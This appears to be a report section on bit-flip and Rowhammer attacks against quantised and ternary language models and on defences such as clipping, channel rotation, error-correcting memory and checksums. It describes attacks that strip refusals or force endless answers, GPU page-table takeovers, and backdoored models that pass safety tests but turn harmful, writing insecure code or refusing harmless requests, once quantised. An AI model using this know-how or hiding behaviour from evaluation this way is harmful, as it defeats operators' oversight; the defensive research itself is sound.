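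Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026), in *Lost in the BF16 Cast*, describe the rounding rule. It starts, as binarisation-aware training does, from a hidden weight w and the average a of |w|, taken over the whole tensor or one row of it. The weight's code is

round(w/a), limited to −1, 0 or +1,

and the model computes with the code times a. For the four weights used earlier as an example, 0.30, −0.02, 0.05 and −0.11, a is 0.12. The codes are 1, 0, 0 and −1, so the model computes with 0.12, 0, 0 and −0.12. A code changes only when its hidden weight crosses half the average magnitude, here 0.06.

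Training under this restriction lets the weights adapt to it, so the rounding errors in the table no longer apply. Released models of this kind include the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon-E and OpenBMB's BitCPM, which have versions with up to about 3 billion weights. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) also lists Maple, a ternary reasoning model that uses about 1 billion of its 20 billion weights at a time.

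Sahai and colleagues fine-tuned two of these models on school maths problems. BitNet 2B-4T then solved 58.4% of a test set of similar problems, and Falcon-E-1B solved 58.8%. These results show that a small ternary model can learn a specific task well, but not that it is generally capable.

The same experiments show how misleading a single score can be. Before releasing a fine-tuned model, developers export it, which turns the hidden weights into final codes. The usual export tools first round them to bfloat16, which can push a weight that has only just crossed the threshold back to where it started. Sahai and colleagues scored each model by a strict rule, which accepts an answer only in the format taught during fine-tuning, and a lenient rule, which takes the last number in the text.

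| Model | Strict score before export | Strict score after export | Change in lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-E-1B | 58.8% | 0.8% | −11.7 points |
| BitNet 2B-4T | 58.4% | 30.9% | +7.6 points |
| BitCPM-0.5B | 36.1% | 0.4% | −23.0 points |

BitNet's score fell by half under one rule and rose under the other. The damage also depended on training settings. At the learning rate Falcon-E's developers recommend, which moves the weights much further, the export made no detectable difference.

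### What a bit flip could do to a ternary language model

A short search of research papers in October 2026 found no tests of random or chosen bit flips on binary or ternary language models that write text. The nearest direct evidence comes from the experiment with binary versions of BERT, which classify text. They withstood random flips in 2% to 5% of their weight bits.

The safest inference is that models with binary or ternary weights tolerate random errors. *RangeGuard* flipped bits in one position at a time in bfloat16 models. Errors in sign bits had no significant effect on accuracy until about one in 100,000 flipped, while errors in exponent bits could be catastrophic at one in a trillion. A binary weight has only a sign bit, and a ternary weight has no exponent. However, a sign flip in an ordinary model usually hits a small weight, whereas all binary weights are the same size.

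Export errors provide a second piece of indirect evidence. In the released Falcon-E and BitCPM models, between 0.8% and 1.8% of the codes differ from those the training rule would give, always by one step. Sahai and colleagues found no consistent effect on how well the released models predict text. The two basic Falcon-E models got slightly worse, BitNet 2B-4T got better and two other Falcon-E models showed no detectable change. The affected weights were all close to a rounding threshold, where either code fits about equally well. This comparison did not test random bit flips, which would also hit weights that have only one suitable code.

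When an attacker chooses which bits to flip, the arithmetic suggests that ternary weights give only modest extra protection. Assuming the same bell curve as before, one flip in a two-bit ternary code can change a weight by at most twice the size of a typical weight, compared with about five times in an 8-bit layer. In RA-BNN's ResNet-20, binarising the weights alone roughly tripled the number of flips needed. Most of the protection came from binarising the signals too, whereas BitNet b1.58 keeps its signals at 8 bits.

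Small changes to the codes can also remove a learned behaviour. When Falcon-E-1B was exported, the share of its answers in the taught format fell from 97.1% to 21.7%. Most of that damage came from the export undoing about 3.9 million code changes, each a single step between neighbouring values, in 0.25% of the model's codes. An attacker could not flip millions of chosen bits, and nobody has looked for a smaller set that would have the same effect. Still, the result shows that a model can lose one behaviour and keep most of its arithmetic even if every weight stays within its three permitted values. Refusals might be as fragile as the taught format was.

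Limiting weights to three values protects a model only if the memory format can't hold other values or the software rejects them. Two bits are enough for a ternary weight, but *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026), which describes a program for running ternary models on ordinary processors, uses eight because the processor's fast multiplication instructions operate on 8-bit integers. In that layout +1 is 00000001, and flipping the top bit turns it into −127. Unless the software rejects that value, the weight changes by 128 times its own size, about 25 times the relative change that a flip can cause in a typical weight in an ordinary 8-bit layer. *Litespark* also gives a memory footprint of 556 MB for 2 billion weights, or about 2.2 bits each, so it is unclear how long the 8-bit copies stay in memory.

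Its remaining parameters stay at higher precision, including the scale factors, the normalisation weights and the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token). BitNet 2B-4T and Falcon-E use one scale factor for a whole tensor, so a flip there would rescale millions of weights. But such a model has only a few hundred scale factors, so an operator could easily keep spare copies of them.

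In one experiment, Sahai and colleagues fine-tuned BitNet 2B-4T without changing any of its ternary codes. Its strict score on the maths problems still rose by 55.9 points, which must have come from changes to the other parameters. Most of the gain was in the format of the answers, because the lenient score rose by only about 5 points, and that rise may have been due to chance. If training can change a model's behaviour this much without altering a ternary weight, an attacker may be able to as well, though whether a few bit flips would be enough is unknown.

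Ternary models therefore look promising for memory that makes random errors. As a defence against an attacker, they have been tested only for ability. An operator can get one only by training a new model or switching to one of the few that exist.

### Clipping weights while the model runs

A less demanding defence keeps the model's format and corrects weights that are out of range. Coalson and colleagues tested this against PrisonBreak, their attack on refusals. Before the model writes each answer, the software compares every weight with the smallest and largest values its layer originally had, and moves any weight outside that range to the nearest limit. An undamaged model has no weights outside the limits, so the check doesn't change its answers. The clipping that Stutz and colleagues studied happens during training and changes what a network learns.

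Clipping worked very well against the original attack. Coalson and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack, restricted to flips that would keep the weight within its layer's limits. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each damaged model complied with.

| Model | No defence | Clipping | Clipping, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 94.3% | 12.6% | 67.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.8% | 1.3% | 64.2% |
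| Qwen2-1.5B | 80.5% | 15.1% | 78.6% |
| Average | 87.2% | 9.6% | 70.2% |

With clipping, the original attack raised compliance very little above that of the undamaged models, which comply with 9.4% of these requests on average. The adaptive attack restored most of the effect that clipping had removed, and against Qwen2-1.5B it was nearly as effective as with no defence.

The original attack's choice of bits explains both results. About 95% of its flips were in the two highest exponent bits of the 16-bit format. Flipping the second-highest exponent bit multiplies a weight smaller than about 0.008 by at least 256, which usually takes it far outside the normal range. The original attack used such flips because they were convenient, but the adaptive attack shows that they were not necessary.

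The clipping result also bears on why 8-bit integers delayed the loss of refusals in the study by Zahran and colleagues. Clipping limits each weight in a 16-bit model to roughly the same range as an 8-bit format does, but the attacker can still choose among many small and medium changes within that range. If the limit itself protected the 8-bit models, clipping should have held up better against the adaptive attack. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and searches differ, but it fits the explanation that 8-bit integers slow this attack by making each change coarse.

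Two defences that do not restrict weights also failed against adaptive attacks. Intention Analysis, which prompts the model to consider the user's purpose before answering, cut the attack's success rate from 88.9% to 7.8%, but an adaptive attack raised it to 88.7%. SafeDecoding, which uses a second, more cautious version of the model to steer the answer, cut the rate to 41.5%, and an adaptive attack raised it to 86.0%. Without the adaptive tests, both clipping and Intention Analysis would have seemed to protect the model almost completely.

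### An attack that clipping barely affects

A language model must also end its answers, which it does by producing a special end token. If it never produces one, it keeps writing until it reaches a length limit, so the operator pays for extra computation and other users wait longer. In *BitHydra*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) caused these overlong answers by flipping between one and four bits in each of ten language models with 1.5 to 16 billion parameters. At least 90% of answers then ran to the limit of 2,048 tokens. Before the attack, nine of the ten models averaged fewer than 390 tokens per answer.

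The attack works in the model's output layer, where each possible token has its own row of weights. The score of the end token is the sum

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …,

where w is that token's row and h the model's final signals. BitHydra flips bits only in this row. The scores of all other tokens stay the same, so the model's preferences among them do not change and the text can remain fluent.

Yan and colleagues tested the same kind of clipping, which limits each layer's weights to their original range. The table shows the share of answers that reached the length limit.

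| Model | No defence | Clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 99% | 79% |

The difference for Qwen1.5-1.8B can't be attributed to the defence, because Yan and colleagues' main experiment also gives 98% without one. Clipping helped a little on DeepSeek-R1-8B, but the model's answers still averaged 1,787 tokens, compared with 384 before the attack. The attack chose its bits without accounting for clipping, so an attacker who planned for the defence could do at least as well.

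This is expected if the weights are stored as integers, as BitHydra describes. An 8-bit code already keeps a flipped weight within about the normal range, so clipping removes almost nothing. When clipping does change a weight, it sets it to the layer's limit instead of restoring the old value. In the end token's row, a single weight at that limit can be enough for the attack to work if it multiplies a signal that is large in every sentence.

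### Spreading out the large signals

Limiting signals to the model's normal range does no better. Coalson and colleagues also tried Ranger, which clips signals instead of weights, and PrisonBreak's average success rate stayed at 87.2%. They think this is because language models normally produce some very large signals, which set the limits too high for the damaged model to exceed. Lower limits would cut off signals that the model needs.

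Those large signals also make some flips fatal, because quantisation limits how far a flip moves a weight but not the signal that multiplies the change. Liu and Chen examined three faults in which a single flipped bit ruined an 8-bit model. In Llama-2-7B, one flip raised perplexity from 5.2 to about 21,800. The flipped weight received its signals from the channel with the largest peak among the layer's 4,096 channels. In Qwen2.5-7B, the flipped weight was also on the channel with the largest peak, which was 141.

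Their defence, Rotated Robustness, spreads such signals over many channels. It works as follows:

1. The operator runs the model on sample text and records the largest signal in each input channel of each layer.
2. A program ranks the channels by this figure and decides how thoroughly to mix each one. Channels with larger peaks get more rounds of mixing.
3. In a round of mixing, two channels with signals p and q become (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2. After k rounds with new partners each time, a channel's signal is spread over 2ᵏ channels, and each receives 1/√(2ᵏ) of it. The program also reverses the signs of some channels.
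4. The program applies the matching transformation to the layer's weights and quantises them to 8 bits again. It does this once, before the model goes into use.
5. Whenever the model runs, the software mixes the incoming signals and multiplies them by the transformed weights.

The result is the same as before, apart from rounding. If X stands for the signals, W for the weights and Q for the mixing, then

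XW = (XQ)(QᵀW),

because Q followed by its transpose Qᵀ changes nothing. For example, suppose that a neuron receives signals of 10 and 2 through weights of 0.3 and 0.1, so its sum is 3.2. After one round of mixing, the signals are 8.49 and 5.66 and the weights are 0.283 and 0.141, and the sum is still 3.2. But a flip that moves a weight by 0.5 can now change the sum by at most 4.2 instead of 5.0. With more rounds the gain grows quickly. Spread over 2,048 channels, Qwen's peak of 141 would contribute only about 3.1 to each.

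### How well rotation works, and what it costs

With random errors in 0.03% of the weight bits, none of the four protected models failed in 1,000 trials. This is a clear improvement for Qwen2.5-7B, which failed in 3.4% of trials without the defence. The other three models failed so rarely without the defence that 1,000 trials with no failures would quite often happen by chance.

The results against chosen flips are stronger. Progressive bit search had ruined every unprotected model within 18 flips. Liu and Chen ran the same search on the rotated weights for up to 100 flips. The table gives perplexity, and a value above 100 again counts as failure.

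| Model | Unprotected, no flips | Rotated, 30 flips | Rotated, 50 flips | Rotated, 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25.2 | 42.4 | 64.8 | 139.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.18 | 5.20 | 5.23 | 5.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.13 | 6.25 | 6.35 | 6.84 |

The two larger models were almost unharmed, while the smallest failed between 75 and 100 flips. Small models have fewer channels to spread a large signal across. It also matters which channels get the most mixing. When Liu and Chen assigned the same amount of mixing to channels at random, Llama-2-7B's perplexity reached 181,000 after 100 flips. With an earlier design of theirs, which spread only the few most extreme channels, the same model's perplexity rose to 26 after 50 flips.

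The models also keep their abilities in the tests done so far. After 100 chosen flips, the protected Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.5% on four subjects from MMLU, 72% on HellaSwag (choosing the sensible end of a story) and 84% on PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). Liu and Chen report that these scores are close to those of the undamaged model. All three tests are multiple-choice, and HellaSwag and PIQA used only 100 questions each. Earlier experiments suggest that such tests can understate the harm to long answers and code. The rotation itself must degrade the two larger models very little, since their perplexity after 30 flips was at most 2% above that of the unprotected originals.

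The defence needs no retraining. On four models with between 125 million and about 12 billion parameters, it added 5% to 14% to the time taken to process a prompt and 0.5% to 10% to the time per generated token.

Much of the benefit comes from rotation in general. QuaRot, an older method that mixes all channels thoroughly, was designed to make 4-bit quantisation more accurate by removing large signals. Liu and Chen adapted it to their 8-bit models, and it protected the larger ones against chosen flips about as well as their own defence. It failed on some of the small models and was slower at reading prompts, adding 14% to 68% to the time. Operators who already use such a rotation to save memory may therefore have some protection against bit flips.

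### The attacker who knows about the rotation

Liu and Chen also considered an attacker who knows exactly how the signals are mixed. They calculated that reproducing the error from each of the three fatal one-bit faults would require this attacker to flip 1,906 bits in the rotated weights of OPT-125M, 6,133 in Qwen2.5-7B and 12,197 in Llama-2-7B.

These numbers are far less reassuring than they look, because an attacker doesn't need to reproduce a fault that was easy in the old weights and can instead search for whatever is easiest in the new ones. An earlier version of the paper reported a figure of more than 17,000 flips for Llama-2-7B and concluded that getting round the defence was physically impossible. The current version drops that claim and states that the calculation is not a lower limit for all attacks.

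The search that ran on the rotated weights is better evidence, because it computed its gradients for the weights as the defence had left them. But progressive bit search was designed for image classifiers, and other searches have beaten it or done things it can't. Liu and Chen do not report running SBFA or GenBFA, which were built for language models, against a rotated model. The search was also used only to ruin the model's predictions. Removing refusals takes a particular change in behaviour and may not depend on a few large signals, so rotation could do much less against PrisonBreak.

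In all the tests, the attacker could change only the 8-bit codes of the model's main layers. This excluded the embeddings as well as the normalisation weights and scale factors. BitHydra targets the end token's row in the output embedding, so these results are not evidence of protection against it. The tests also excluded the targets of CoarseHammer and Flip-S.

Within the main layers, though, rotation has the best record of any defence tested on language models. It raised the number of flips an attack needed from at most 18 to more than 100 on models of useful size, with almost no loss of ability and no retraining. Clipping adds even less overhead, but it lost most of its effect against attacks that took the limits into account.

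## Real machines, and attackers who can rewrite whole weights

In simulation, an attacker can flip any bit he chooses. Real memory has a limited number of weak cells in fixed places, so a defence that raises the number of flips needed may work on a real machine even if it fails in simulation. The defence stops working if the attacker can get enough flips, or if he can change memory without flipping the weights' bits.

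Yao, Rakin and Fan showed in 2020 that attacks on quantised networks were practical. Their attack, DeepHammer, used Rowhammer on ordinary main memory to flip chosen bits in quantised image classifiers, and within minutes reduced their accuracy to the level of guessing. But most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory.

### How many flips an attacker can get

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first Rowhammer attack to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card. On a workstation card, the Nvidia RTX A6000, it caused eight flips in four memory banks, which together hold about half a gigabyte. It caused none on a data-centre A100 or a laptop RTX 3080.

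Lin and colleagues tried four of the eight flips on five 16-bit image classifiers, making up to 50 attempts per model with the weights in a different position each time. Two of the flips landed on the top exponent bit of a weight, and just one such flip cut accuracy from 57–80% to about 0.1%. The other two landed on fraction bits and had almost no effect.

The same card would have been far less useful to an attacker if the weights had been 8-bit. Only one of the eight flips hit the top bit of a byte, where a flip changes an 8-bit weight most, and progressive bit search usually needs about ten or more chosen flips. Quantisation therefore gave real protection against what this attack could do in 2025.

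That protection depended on the attack being weak, and later attacks on the same type of card found far more flips. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compiles the published counts. The last column of the table converts them into the share of bits that can flip.

| Attack | Card | Flips per GB | Share of bits that can flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | 1 in 537 million |
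| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 | 1 in 477 million |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | 1 in 191 million |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 | 1 in 11 million |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 1 in 75,000 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 1 in 23,000 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 1 in 114,000 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 1 in 118,000 |

The number of bit flips varies widely between cards. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 17 RTX A6000 cards and got flips on 16 of them, ranging from 233 to 4,051 per gigabyte and averaging 1,032. They got none on eight cards of the newer RTX 6000 Ada generation. GeForge also worked on a consumer card, the RTX 3060, where it produced 1,171 flips, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

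GPUThor worked on the four types of card in the table but not on any of the others that Lin and colleagues tried, including cards with HBM, the stacked memory found in data-centre processors such as the A100. These failures are only weak evidence that those cards are safe. Four banks of an A6000 yielded eight flips in 2025 and 57,247 in 2026, because the attack had improved. Some versions of HBM also correct errors inside the chip, which could hide single flips from a test.

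### Whether so many flips are enough

For a small network, binarisation still looks like a strong defence against an attacker who can only hammer the weights. RA-BNN's fully binary ResNet-20 failed after 1,080 chosen flips. GPUThor found about 1,500 flips an hour on the A6000, but an attacker could not make the 1,080 flips needed there, because the network has only about 270,000 one-bit weights. At one weak cell per 75,000 bits, the memory holding them would contain about four weak cells on average, and each flips in only one direction. Even on the A5000, it would contain only about twelve.

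A language model offers a much larger target. Eight billion 8-bit weights would cover about 850,000 weak cells on the A6000, though any particular bit would have only one chance in 75,000 of lying on one. If a model has only two fatal bits, as several 8-bit models in the SBFA experiments seemed to, the attacker has to move the model around in memory until one of those bits lines up with a weak cell. The biases and normalisation weights are easier to hit. In the largest case that Abumandour and colleagues measured, these filled about 1.2 MB, which would contain about 126 weak cells at the same density. Perhaps half of those cells could flip, given the data stored in them. That is more than the median of 24 random flips that reduced their most resistant language model to guessing. They ran their own hardware test in main memory, so for graphics cards this is only a calculation.

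### One flip that opens the whole memory

Three of the 2026 attacks, GeForge, GDDRHammer and GPUBreach, target page tables instead of weights. Page tables translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. They normally keep each program out of the others' data, and a GPU stores them in the same memory as everything else. If a flip gives the attacker's program control of its own page table, the program can read and write any memory location on the card.

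Hu and colleagues reached this point from a program without special privileges, which in an average of 63 seconds could read and write all of the card's memory and all of the host computer's main memory. Their attack on main memory worked with the IOMMU switched off. The IOMMU is hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can reach. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, took full control of the host with the IOMMU on, by exploiting errors in Nvidia's driver. With GPUThor's faster hammering, the whole attack took about a minute on each of the four cards, including the time to find a suitable flip. With GPUHammer's method, it took almost 22 hours on the A6000.

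An attacker who can overwrite whole weights doesn't need to limit how many bits he flips. RA-BNN's ImageNet test stopped at 5,000 flips, and that many bits would fit into 625 bytes. Binary storage doesn't prevent the attack, because every pattern of zeros and ones is a valid set of binary weights. The attacker could replace the whole network with another of the same shape, trained to do what he wants. He would be limited to networks that binary weights can express, but some of those work well enough for people to use them.

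None of these researchers overwrote a binary network. The conclusion follows from what write access allows an attacker to do, though Lin and colleagues did use GPUBreach to copy the weights of a running language model.

The attacker must run a program on the same card. Sharing a card with strangers is therefore the most obvious risk, but a compromised program on a private workstation would also give an attacker this access. Some data-centre cards can be split into partitions with separate memory for each customer. The GPUHammer paper says this should prevent one customer from corrupting another's data, while the GPUBreach paper lists the effect on its own attack as unknown.

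### What error correction stopped

Every attack in the table before GPUThor assumed that error correction was off. Error correction is optional on cards of this type and takes up 6.25% of the memory. It slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in tests by Lin and colleagues. Two cloud providers rented out such cards with error correction off by default, according to the GPUBreach paper. After GPUHammer, Nvidia urged customers to switch it on (The Hacker News, 2025).

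The experiments with GPUThor suggest that an A6000 stores one byte of check data for every 16 bytes, which is enough to correct one flipped bit in those 16 bytes and to detect two. Three flips can produce the same error pattern as a single flip. The hardware then flips a fourth bit that was correct, and the program continues with bad data.

Lin and colleagues attacked four banks of an A6000 with error correction on. They caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one that it did not detect. Without error correction, an attack on four banks had caused 57,247 flips. The two runs used different procedures, so the comparison is rough, but error correction clearly removed nearly all the flips that an attacker could use to change weights unnoticed. Each detected but uncorrectable error ends every program on the card and forces a reset, and the attack caused about one an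 hour. An operator would lose service but would reload clean weights.

Error correction failed to protect the page tables. The one undetected error was enough to give the attacker full control of the host, even with the IOMMU on. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in usable positions, and an attacker could exploit them because the card lets programs run for about 10 milliseconds after it detects an error. This required the IOMMU to be off. Preparing the attack took about four days with error correction on, while the whole attack took about a minute without it.

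The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports this result for four types of card. The paper demonstrates it only on the A6000, because the researchers rented the other three from a provider that did not let them switch error correction on. They estimate about three detected errors an hour for the A5000.

Nvidia issued a new security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, passed the guidance on to its members. OSG warned that updating the driver does not fully solve the problem and told them to enable both error correction and the IOMMU. This is still good advice, because these protections stop most direct attacks on weights and block the easier ways of turning a page-table error into control of the host.

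Nobody is known to have used these attacks outside a laboratory so far. OffSeq's security bulletin, *Three Rowhammer attacks targeting GDDR6*, lists no known real-world use of GDDRHammer, GeForge or GPUBreach. Root (2026) still called this type of attack largely theoretical in *GPUThor*, a September article for the security company Kaspersky. Criminals usually have easier ways into a computer. Attacks outside the laboratory could still follow, since the code for several of them is public and The Next Web reports that GPUThor's code is due on 15 November.

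### Changes made before the model is loaded

An attacker who can fine-tune a model or replace its file doesn't need Rowhammer. Their weights are in the permitted format, so it doesn't matter how many bits differ from the original. Sahai and colleagues showed with ternary models that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour even when its weights can take only a few values.

Many operators download a 16-bit model and quantise it themselves. Zahran and colleagues tested whether the rounding erases an attacker's changes. They used bit flips to remove the refusals of 16-bit models, then quantised the damaged models. Conversion to 8 bits changed the attack success rate by less than 5%. Conversion to 4 bits lowered it by about 35% on average, so some of the refusals returned.

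The size of the rounding steps fits this result. With one scale factor per channel, rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, which is 0.4% of the channel's largest weight at 8 bits and 7% at 4 bits. A large change to a weight survives either kind of rounding. Rounding to 4 bits also alters all the undamaged weights, which may disrupt a change that depended on their exact values. Rounding to 4 bits is not a dependable repair, because it reverses only part of the damage and the operator can't choose which part.

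Quantisation can even trigger the harm. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, prepared language models that behaved normally at full precision but harmfully once a user quantised them. The attack relies on the fact that many different weights round to the same code. Suppose that the largest weight in a group is 0.7, so that the 4-bit step is 0.1. Every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 then becomes 0.3. The attack has three stages:

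1. The attacker trains a model to behave harmfully and quantises it.
2. He works out the range within which each full-precision weight can move without changing its code.
3. He trains the full-precision model to behave well again, keeping every weight within its range.

The published model passes safety tests, but quantising it restores the harmful version exactly. In the example, each weight can move within a range 0.1 wide at 4 bits and about 0.0055 wide at 8 bits, so coarser formats let the attacker change weights more. Egashira and colleagues still succeeded with both 4-bit and 8-bit formats. Their harmful models wrote insecure code, inserted content the attacker chose into answers or refused harmless requests.

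Value limits offer no protection here, because the harmful weights are all values the format allows. Checking that the file is genuine doesn't help either if the publisher is the attacker. The operator has to test the quantised model that will run, because tests of the 16-bit version are weak evidence of how it will behave.

### Checking weights instead of limiting them

A value limit accepts any wrong weight that is within range. Checks and error-correcting codes are meant to preserve every weight exactly, so they are useful against every kind of tampering with stored weights, whether the attacker wants to ruin accuracy, plant a trigger or remove refusals. They also leave clean accuracy unchanged and need no retraining. However, some of them work only when the software runs them, and all of them depend on data or programs that an attacker might also change.

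The simplest check is a stored sum for each group of weights. Two flips can cancel in such a sum, as they can in RADAR's checksums. Cancelling is easiest in a binary layer, where changing one weight from plus to minus and another from minus to plus leaves the sum unchanged. In an 8-bit layer, the two flipped bits must also have the same place value.

A cryptographic hash closes this gap. It reduces the whole model to a short number, and nobody has a practical way to find a different model with the same number. However, the software has to read every weight for each check, and a model tampered with just after one check will run until the next.

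DeepNcode (2024) instead changes how memory represents each quantised weight. It gives each permitted value a longer pattern of bits, chosen so that a few flips produce a pattern that matches no permitted value, which the software can recognise. The paper reports that attacks on 8-bit networks needed up to about 12 times as many flips, and that the longer patterns took at least 50% more memory. That increase in flips is within the range of 3 to 30 times estimated for binary weights, but without the accuracy loss that binarisation causes.

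Such encodings suit binary weights less well. If each weight is encoded separately, correcting any single flip takes 12 bits for an 8-bit weight, 7 for a 4-bit weight and 3 for a binary one, which would triple the size of a binary model. Protecting many weights together takes much less extra storage, which is why error-correcting memory needs only one extra byte for every 16.

The table compares these protections with those that limit values.

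| Protection | What it does | Main cost | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory (A6000) | Corrects one flip in 16 bytes and detects two | 6.25% of memory, 3–10% of speed | Some triple flips, ordinary writes |
| Checksums | Detect most small changes | Extra time for each check | Flips that cancel, changes between checks |
| Cryptographic hash | Detects any change | Reading the whole model | Changes between checks |
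| DeepNcode | Detects a few flips per weight | At least 50% more memory | Whole weights written in the correct code |
| Binary weights | Raise the number of flips needed | Retraining, lower accuracy | Whole-weight rewriting, flips in high-precision tensors |
| Clipping while the model runs | Corrects weights that are out of range | A comparison for every weight | Harmful flips within the range |

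Error-correcting memory does not help against an attacker who has write access. Whenever a program writes to memory, the hardware calculates new check data to match, so an overwritten weight passes the check. Checksums and hashes can detect the change, but only if the attacker can't also replace the stored value or switch off the program that compares it. Keeping the checksums and hashes in the host's main memory may not be enough, because GDDRHammer and GPUBreach reached that memory too, so the safest place for them is another machine.

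### Attacks on the program that uses the weights

A model's answers depend on its program code as well as its weights. Lin and colleagues showed this with GPUBreach by changing one branch instruction in cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for multiplying matrices. A branch instruction decides which part of the program runs next. They tested the change on five image classifiers that used the library.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in running time |
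|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 0.12% | +1.3% |
| VGG16 | 72.2% | 0.10% | −4.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 0.10% | −6.6% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.2% | 0.10% | −2.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 69.9% | 0.10% | −6.6% |

Most such changes do nothing useful for an attacker. None of the researchers' 1,000 attempts with randomly chosen branches harmed all the models, and they needed a systematic search to find this change.

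Protections that guard only the weights can't detect or prevent this attack. The weights are still correct, so every checksum matches and clipping has nothing to correct. Binary weights keep their fixed magnitude, but a program that combines them wrongly will still give wrong answers. The calculated limits on what one flip can do all depend on the multiplication being correct. A binary network would probably use different routines from those in the test, so this particular change might not affect it, but its own routines would be just as vulnerable.

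Lin and colleagues call the attack stealthy because users normally can't inspect the code on the card. However, an operator who regularly tested the classifier on a few images with known answers would notice almost at once that it got nearly all of them wrong. A change that affected only certain inputs would be much harder to catch, but Lin and colleagues did not demonstrate one.

BitShield (2025) is designed to protect networks that a compiler has turned into stand-alone programs. It checks the program code as well as the weights while the network runs, because its designers had found that flips in the code could change a network's answers and get round earlier defences that guarded only weights. They mixed the checks into the network's own calculations, so that an attacker can't easily disable them with a few flips, and report an average slowdown of only a few per cent. But an attacker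 who can write anywhere in memory could replace the weights, the code and the checks together. A separate machine could still detect this by sending test questions and checking the answers, provided that the damage affects the answers to those questions.
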